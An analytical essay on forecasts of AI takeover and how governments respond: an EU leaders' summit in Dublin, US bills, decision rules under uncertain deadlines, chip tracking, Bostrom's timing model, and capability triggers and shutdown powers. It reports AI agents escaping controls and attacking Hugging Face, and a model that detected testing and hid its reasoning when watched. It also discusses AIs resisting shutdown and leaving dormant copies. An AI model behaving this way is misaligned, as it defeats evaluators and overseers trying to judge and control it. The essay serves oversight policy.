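The leaders of the EU's 27 member states held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. They had invited two outside speakers, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Christiano had opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November. Two days later, Hinton told an audience that he had been the one scaring other people, but that hearing Christiano say it "might happen in the next 18 months" was "terrifying". He said he planned to pass the warning on to the EU leaders and see how they reacted.

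The claim about timing changed as people repeated it.

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 9–10 November | High risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "meaningful risk" within 6 to 12 months or 6 to 18 months |
| Hinton, 11 November | It "might happen in the next 18 months" |
| Digi24, citing The Telegraph, before the summit | AI will take control within three years and kill people unless someone stops it |
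| Irish and EU leaders, after the summit | No date |

Hinton's version keeps the uncertainty but leaves out how likely Christiano thought the event was. Digi24 reported the risk as a certainty. If EU leaders read the coverage on the way to Dublin, they may have seen a stronger claim than anyone made in Toronto.

No published account of the meeting establishes that Hinton gave the leaders the 18-month figure. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI. The fullest accounts come from Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, neither of whom mentioned a date. Martin said Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation, according to Cate McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Von der Leyen said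 Hinton had described "enormous risks", specifically "runaway AI".

Hinton had said two days earlier that he would pass on the warning, so he probably did. If so, the two leaders remembered the danger and the remedy but either did not think the deadline worth repeating or did not want to be associated with it. Hinton may instead have left out the deadline because he thought heads of government would respond better to a request. He did ask Europe to begin setting up global governance of AI, and von der Leyen repeated this at her press conference, according to Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ*.

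#### What the leaders said

Before the meeting, von der Leyen had raised the possibility of AI slipping out of control, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reports. Afterwards she compared frontier AI to medicines, which companies must test thoroughly before they can sell them. An untested drug harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory, but an AI model could speed up AI research, escape or attack other systems before its developer releases it. The comparison leaves out this difference, which matters for near dates. Regulation based on the rules for medicines would therefore have to begin during training.

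The prepared agenda gave little space to AI takeover. The Council's background note dealt with disinformation, privacy, discrimination and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). These harms already exist, so leaders can discuss them without deciding whose forecast to believe. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, talked about drones in Ukraine that are learning to find and kill people.

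The most urgent language was about investment. Mensch told the leaders that Europe needed speed, money and close coordination to lead the race, and his company rejects the calls for a slowdown. French President Emmanuel Macron wrote after the meeting that "we have no time to lose". Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that he was asking Europe to invest more, decide faster and give its own AI companies their first large contracts.

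European leaders have a serious argument for building a strong AI industry of their own. If nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, Europe can regulate what companies sell in its market but has little control over what they train elsewhere. A strong European industry would give the EU more influence in any global agreement. But it would also add another competitor to the race, and new data centres would take years to build, so the EU might not gain that influence until after Christiano's three years had passed.

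#### What they decided

As expected of an informal summit, the leaders made no major decisions on frontier AI. They agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later. That is a normal interval for EU leaders, but nearly half of the shortest period in which Christiano saw a meaningful risk. AI's effects on society will also be the main theme of a 2027 summit on social policy.

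Von der Leyen said European "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion in investment and promised a financing proposal for the next summit, at the end of November. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Disputes over the EU's next long-term budget had already delayed the gigafactory plan, which suggests that having little time does not make European governments act quickly, even when they agree on the goal.

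Estonia and Finland made the most concrete safety proposal. Before the summit they asked the EU to set up a common system for responding to serious AI incidents, as 24hod.sk's *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (2026) reports. They did not ask for a slowdown, and Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, wanted Europe to invest in AI so that it would not depend on foreign suppliers as it once had for fossil fuels. In Finland 66% of businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 37% across the EU, so the country has more to lose than most if widely used systems fail.

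A shared response system could help contain a loss of control that is still reversible. Agents that escape from a data centre in one country can attack computers in another within minutes, and 27 governments that have never practised together would waste time working out whom to call. The system would be useful whether it was needed in 2027 or 2040, but of little help after a point of no return. The leaders did not adopt the proposal in Dublin.

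The EU is better placed than the US Congress to act quickly, because the Commission can already enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission could demand more information from developers without waiting for a new treaty or the February meeting. António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' summits, said the EU's experience with the Act would help it shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

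### Whether any measure followed from a date

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, five days before the employees' open letter. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September, before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. These legislators may have heard earlier forecasts, but the best-known warnings of the autumn cannot have prompted the bills. The attack on Hugging Face did come before the bills, between 11 and 13 July, although a bill as detailed as the FRONTIER Act was probably already in preparation by then.

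Sponsors also point to incidents when explaining their proposals. Sanders's office justified the ban by listing cases in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or broken into other organisations' computers. It added that the same companies had promised to pause or stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and had taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises. Sanders said that Congress must act "before it is too late" but did not say when that would be.

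The White House accord is the measure most likely to have resulted from a near date. In an essay published 17 days before the signing, Amodei gave an estimate of 6 to 12 months and asked for outside checks on companies, and the accord includes outside auditors. But he had based his estimate on the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to separate the influence of the date from the influence of the attack. The companies also had commercial reasons to prefer voluntary rules, and Trump had reasons to respond in some way after rejecting regulation.

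Elections seem to have hurried politicians too. The Los Angeles Times reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, rushed out AI proposals in September. Public concern about AI was growing, though not necessarily about an AI takeover. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A politician who responds to that concern by limiting data centres might slow AI development without believing any forecast of superintelligence.

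Politicians who were influenced by a near date have good reasons not to say so. Voters can see that an AI attacked a company, but they cannot check whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028, and an official who names a year may look foolish when it passes. Sriram Krishnan's reported anger over Kokotajlo's revised forecast would have made that risk clear to others in Washington. Near dates may also have influenced officials indirectly, by leading them to see the July attack as an early sign of something worse when they might otherwise have treated it as an ordinary security failure.

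If every prominent forecaster had expected superintelligence in 2050, Congress would probably still have considered shutdown rules after agents attacked Hugging Face, and EU leaders would still have worried about depending on American technology. It is harder to imagine Sanders and Casar proposing an immediate pause, because they could have asked for the new department first and given it several years to write its rules. Near dates therefore seem to have affected how drastic some proposals were more than whether governments acted at all, and the most drastic proposal is the least likely to pass.

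## Choosing a policy when the deadline is unknown

A government can decide what to do about superintelligence this year without knowing when it will arrive. It has to weigh two possible mistakes: paying for a measure long before anyone needs it, and waiting until the measure no longer works. A simple rule is to act now if

(chance that the threshold passes before the next opportunity to decide) × (loss that acting would avert) > cost of acting early

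The threshold here is the last date on which starting the measure would still help, so it already allows for the lead time. The cost is only the extra cost of starting now instead of at the next opportunity. If the threshold has not passed by that opportunity, the government can still act and has lost nothing by waiting.

Suppose a government reviews its AI policy every December and, for each of three measures, estimates a 10% chance that the threshold will pass before the next review. The figures in the table are invented.

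| Measure | Cost of acting a year early | Loss it would avert | Expected gain at 10% | Decision | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | $1 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | Act | 2% |
| Equipment to monitor chips | $8 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | Wait | 16% |
| Halt to large training runs | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | Wait | 20% |

A policy's break-even chance is its cost divided by the loss it would avert. Someone who puts the chance at 4% and someone who puts it at 15% should both set up the register and put off the halt, so they can agree on these policies despite their different forecasts.

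The time between decisions matters too. If the legislature will not reconsider buying monitoring equipment for four years, and the chance that the deadline passes in that period is 34%, the expected gain rises to $17 billion. The government should then buy the equipment now, provided the $8 billion is a one-off cost. A halt costs $200 billion every year, so four years of it would cost $800 billion for an expected gain of $340 billion.

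### Where the rule breaks down

A large enough loss can justify almost any measure under this rule. Suppose a government values human extinction at $1 quintillion, which is thousands of years of current world output. It should pay up to $1 trillion for a measure that removes a one-in-a-million risk. But an opponent can claim that the same measure has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, perhaps by driving AI development into secret laboratories. The decision then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either. Christiano's November estimate for the coming year, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", is far larger, so his case does not need an astronomical loss. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, would deny that anyone can defend such a figure.

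The measure may also fail, so the loss it would avert has to be multiplied by the chance that it works. If the $1,000 billion in the table is based on a halt that is certain to work, and the true chance of success is 25%, the break-even chance rises from 20% to 80%. A halt that stopped only the most careful companies could increase the danger.

The losses from a halt are also hard to estimate, because they include the benefits people would have gotten from better AI. If that AI would have cured common diseases, the companies' lost revenue would be a small part of the total.

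### Preparing for a halt without starting one

Cheap measures pass the test most easily. Barnett recommends five measures that he expects to cost relatively little. He writes that they "do not constitute a halt" but would make one possible.

He wants governments to find out where AI chips are and to require new chips to prove their location, using hardware that owners cannot switch off. A chip that failed to prove its location would stop working. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Governments would also use export controls on manufacturing equipment to keep chip production in a few places, where it is easier to track.

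His third recommendation is to pay for research on devices that can detect whether a chip is training a model or running one. Prototypes exist, but inspectors would need devices that could withstand tampering by a state. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and their employees could blow the whistle safely. Governments could also station permanent inspectors at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The United States and China could start to build trust by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

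Barnett argues that a government would need much the same equipment to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. His measures could therefore appeal to people who don't expect to ever want a halt.

He doesn't estimate the measures' downsides, and some look much less burdensome than others. Companies already collect most of the information they would have to report, but discouraging small buyers from owning chips would make universities and start-ups depend on a few cloud companies. Export controls could also backfire. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord warns that by 2035 they may have given China 13 years of practice at making its own chips. The controls may keep production concentrated for a few years and then leave the world with two supply chains, so the case for them depends partly on an early date.

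### Slowing down to build the brakes

Barnett's preparations would take years, and Christiano thinks governments could need them within a year. According to the summary published with his lectures, Christiano therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later.

thezvi worries most about theft, because a company that delays the release of a dangerous model gives thieves time to steal it. If they succeeded, he adds, the company would be in a close race with someone even less able to take precautions, and could no longer risk pausing.

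Suppose a company needs six months to study a dangerous model, and thieves have a 10% chance of stealing it each month. The chance of a theft during the study is 47%. If the company first spends three months improving its security and cuts the monthly chance to 2%, the chance of a theft during the study falls to 11%. The early delay makes the later one much more useful, but only if the company uses the early delay to improve security.

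Oversight may also be harder to set up later. According to BetaKit, Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. Inspectors who start while they can still understand the work would have some basis for judging those checks.

*AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, also puts the slowdown first. The slowdown is meant to allow time for independent tests of dangerous capabilities, shared monitoring of incidents and ways to detect secret development. In this order, however, rivals would have to slow down before anyone could verify that the others had. An unverified slowdown is easier to accept for a few months than for several years, especially for a country with a lead.

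### What a delay costs

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the widely read *Superintelligence* (2014), would put most of the delay later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths.

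He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if

(1 − risk that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

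This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die during each year of waiting. The table gives a simplified version of Bostrom's calculation, in which safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Risk if launched now | Risk after a year | People now alive who benefit if launched now | If launched after a year |
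|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 95% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 53.6% |

At a risk of 5%, more people die waiting than the research saves. At 20% the two numbers are almost equal, and at 50% it is better to wait. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually under ten years unless the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. But if research reduces the risk very slowly, it can be better to launch early, because waiting achieves so little.

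Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of his scenarios the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He also finds that a fixed delay is worse than a policy of launching sooner when a system passes safety tests and later when it fails them. The tests in his model are crude, and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe would pass three in a row about half the time.

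This plan requires the developer to keep an AGI secure throughout the pause, which Christiano thinks companies cannot yet do. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The calculation also counts only people alive now. Someone who cares about future generations too would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added that it leaves out important factors and does not settle which date would be best overall. One commenter expected people to quote the paper anyway as a vague argument for speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent.

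Kokotajlo disputes how much would be lost by waiting. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down. He thinks that under this deal AI could still transform the world and the economy might double every year. If weaker AI could deliver much of the medicine, fewer people would die during the delay. Bostrom accepts this reasoning, and thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years.

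### Acting in haste, or for the wrong year

A government that acts as if the deadline is near may also choose a bad policy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. For example, companies and officials who have adapted to a limit on training compute may resist changing it after better algorithms have made it useless.

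The policy writer Anton Leicht is more worried about who gains power. American officials have considered restricting open models and have limited the best models to trusted partners, while intelligence agencies have gained influence over AI policy at the expense of technology entrepreneurs. In *Locked Down*, Leicht writes that the government often partly reverses such moves, but that some of each usually stays in place and leaves power more concentrated. He accepts that the security risks are real and wants measures that spread some of the power. Legislators could help by making emergency powers expire unless they vote to renew them.

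A plan that assumes this kind of AI will arrive in 2027 can also fail if it arrives in 2035. Ord's median estimate for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He points out that by 2035 a president nobody can name today will be in office, the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may have invaded Taiwan, and the public may want much stricter rules. People who warned of an earlier date may have lost their influence.

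Ord would therefore not give up on slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same holds for a five-year doctorate on alignment, unless the student is much more confident than Ord that transformative AI will arrive soon. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that money and trained people accumulate. It gives the effective altruism movement's past growth rate as 10–25% a year. At that rate, a field would be between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large after nine years.

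A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagrees with part of this and argues that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if the date is late, but that the reverse is less true. Securing a data centre is a good example, since theft will still be a problem in 2035. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early date, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting later ones.

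He argues that officials who would prefer to wait for certainty will probably get it only when the events are upon them. He compares someone who picks whichever credible date they like to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

However, waiting might make agreement easier. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord thinks the United States and China are more likely to agree not to build superintelligence once existing systems make the danger obvious. But by then there may be more chips to find, better algorithms and perhaps a dangerous model that nobody can prove has been deleted. Governments may become willing to act just as acting becomes harder, which is a good reason to develop ways of verifying an agreement before one is reached.

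### A date, a trigger or a standing power

Lawmakers can deal with an unknown deadline in three main ways. They can set a fixed date on which a restriction starts or ends. They can write a capability trigger, which takes the form "if a model can do X, its developer must do Y". Or they can give officials a standing power to intervene whenever the officials judge it necessary.

| Design | Threshold comes early | Threshold comes late | Nobody notices the threshold |
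|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The restriction starts too late | People bear the cost for years, or the restriction ends too soon | The restriction still applies |
| Capability trigger | It works if the tests and the response are ready | It costs little in the meantime | It never goes off |
| Standing power | Officials can act within days if they are prepared | It goes unused, or officials misuse it | Officials may act on suspicion, or not at all |

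#### Fixed dates

Suppose a law limits large training runs from 1 January 2029. The invented forecaster from the background section gives superintelligence a 21% chance of arriving before then. She also sees a 50% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2035 even without the law. In that case, companies would have spent seven years under restrictions with the danger still ahead, and legislators would have been under pressure to repeal the law long before the end of that period.

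But a limit that takes effect on a fixed date does not depend on a test or an alert official to detect danger. Once in force, it applies to any model whose training would exceed it, including a dangerous model that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

#### Capability triggers

The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. The companies also decide for themselves what to do when a model crosses a threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the release of GPT-6 Astra. The model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.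 OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

A legal trigger with independent testers would take the decision away from a company that is afraid of its rivals. But a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested could still mislead the testers. The law could treat an inconclusive test as a failed one, so that a developer had to show that its model was below the trigger. This would cause more false alarms, but it would have stopped the release of Astra if 80,000 Hours describes the testers' verdict accurately.

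A trigger also has to go off well before the danger, because the remedy takes time. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the government needs a year's warning. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so the trigger should be set at 250 hours. If they double every two months, they grow 64-fold, and the trigger should be set at about 31 hours. Press reports put Astra at about 40 hours in September 2026, so it would already have set off the 31-hour trigger. Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right figure, but any trigger will need a large margin if AI starts to speed up its own development.

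#### Standing powers

Officials with a standing power can respond to dangers that legislators did not foresee. But they need to know what is happening inside the companies and be willing to stop a valuable product on incomplete evidence. A law that requires proof of an imminent catastrophe, as the FRONTIER Act comes close to doing, may leave them unable to act until it is too late.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast or shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Gruetzemacher thinks developers and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. They suit accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. For an AI that resists, he proposes steps that officials would have to authorise, from isolating some computers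 to shutting down networks and eventually the power supply. Officials would also have to remove any dormant copies of the AI before restoring service.

Cutting the power could kill large numbers of people, so a government that has never prepared for such a shutdown will be very reluctant to order one. Gruetzemacher therefore wants backup power and reserves of food and medicine. These would save lives in a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one in time.

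### Measures that help at either date

Combining the three designs can cover some of the gaps in each. A government could set low triggers, let officials intervene when the tests are inconclusive, and review both on a fixed date each year. The table compares some individual measures for a threshold in 2028 and for one in 2040.

| Measure | Threshold in 2028 | Threshold in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | May gain the time that other remedies need | Forgoes years of benefits, and may not last |
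| Better security for models | Makes a pause safer | Still prevents theft |
| Reports on unreleased models | May reveal an acceleration in time | Give officials years of data for setting triggers |
| Shutdown equipment and drills | Useful if companies start now | Useful if companies keep them up to date |
| Register of chips | Probably incomplete | Much more complete than if work began later |
| Training of safety researchers | Most finish too late | Could be the most valuable of all |

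Security, reporting and shutdown drills are worth having in both columns, and they would also help against ordinary hackers and faulty software. An immediate halt has the widest range of results, so the case for it depends most on the forecast and on how bad the government thinks the outcome would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient, or better able to absorb harm and recover, because these are useful however AI turns out. Gruetzemacher agrees that resilience is easier to achieve politically than a pause. He also thinks it could matter even against a superintelligence, because people could rely on physical limits that intelligence cannot overcome, such as a power switch that only a person can operate by hand. The switch would help only if the AI could not persuade or trick that person into leaving the power on.

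Resilience and control can conflict. Barnett wants chips kept in a small number of monitored data centres so that governments can enforce a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a single failure or theft would then do more damage and everyone else would have less experience of defending themselves. A government that expects the point of no return soon has more reason to accept concentrating chips as Barnett proposes, while one that expects it in 2040 has longer to build up defences. Either government can require companies to secure their models and report what the models can do before it decides how far to concentrate AI.
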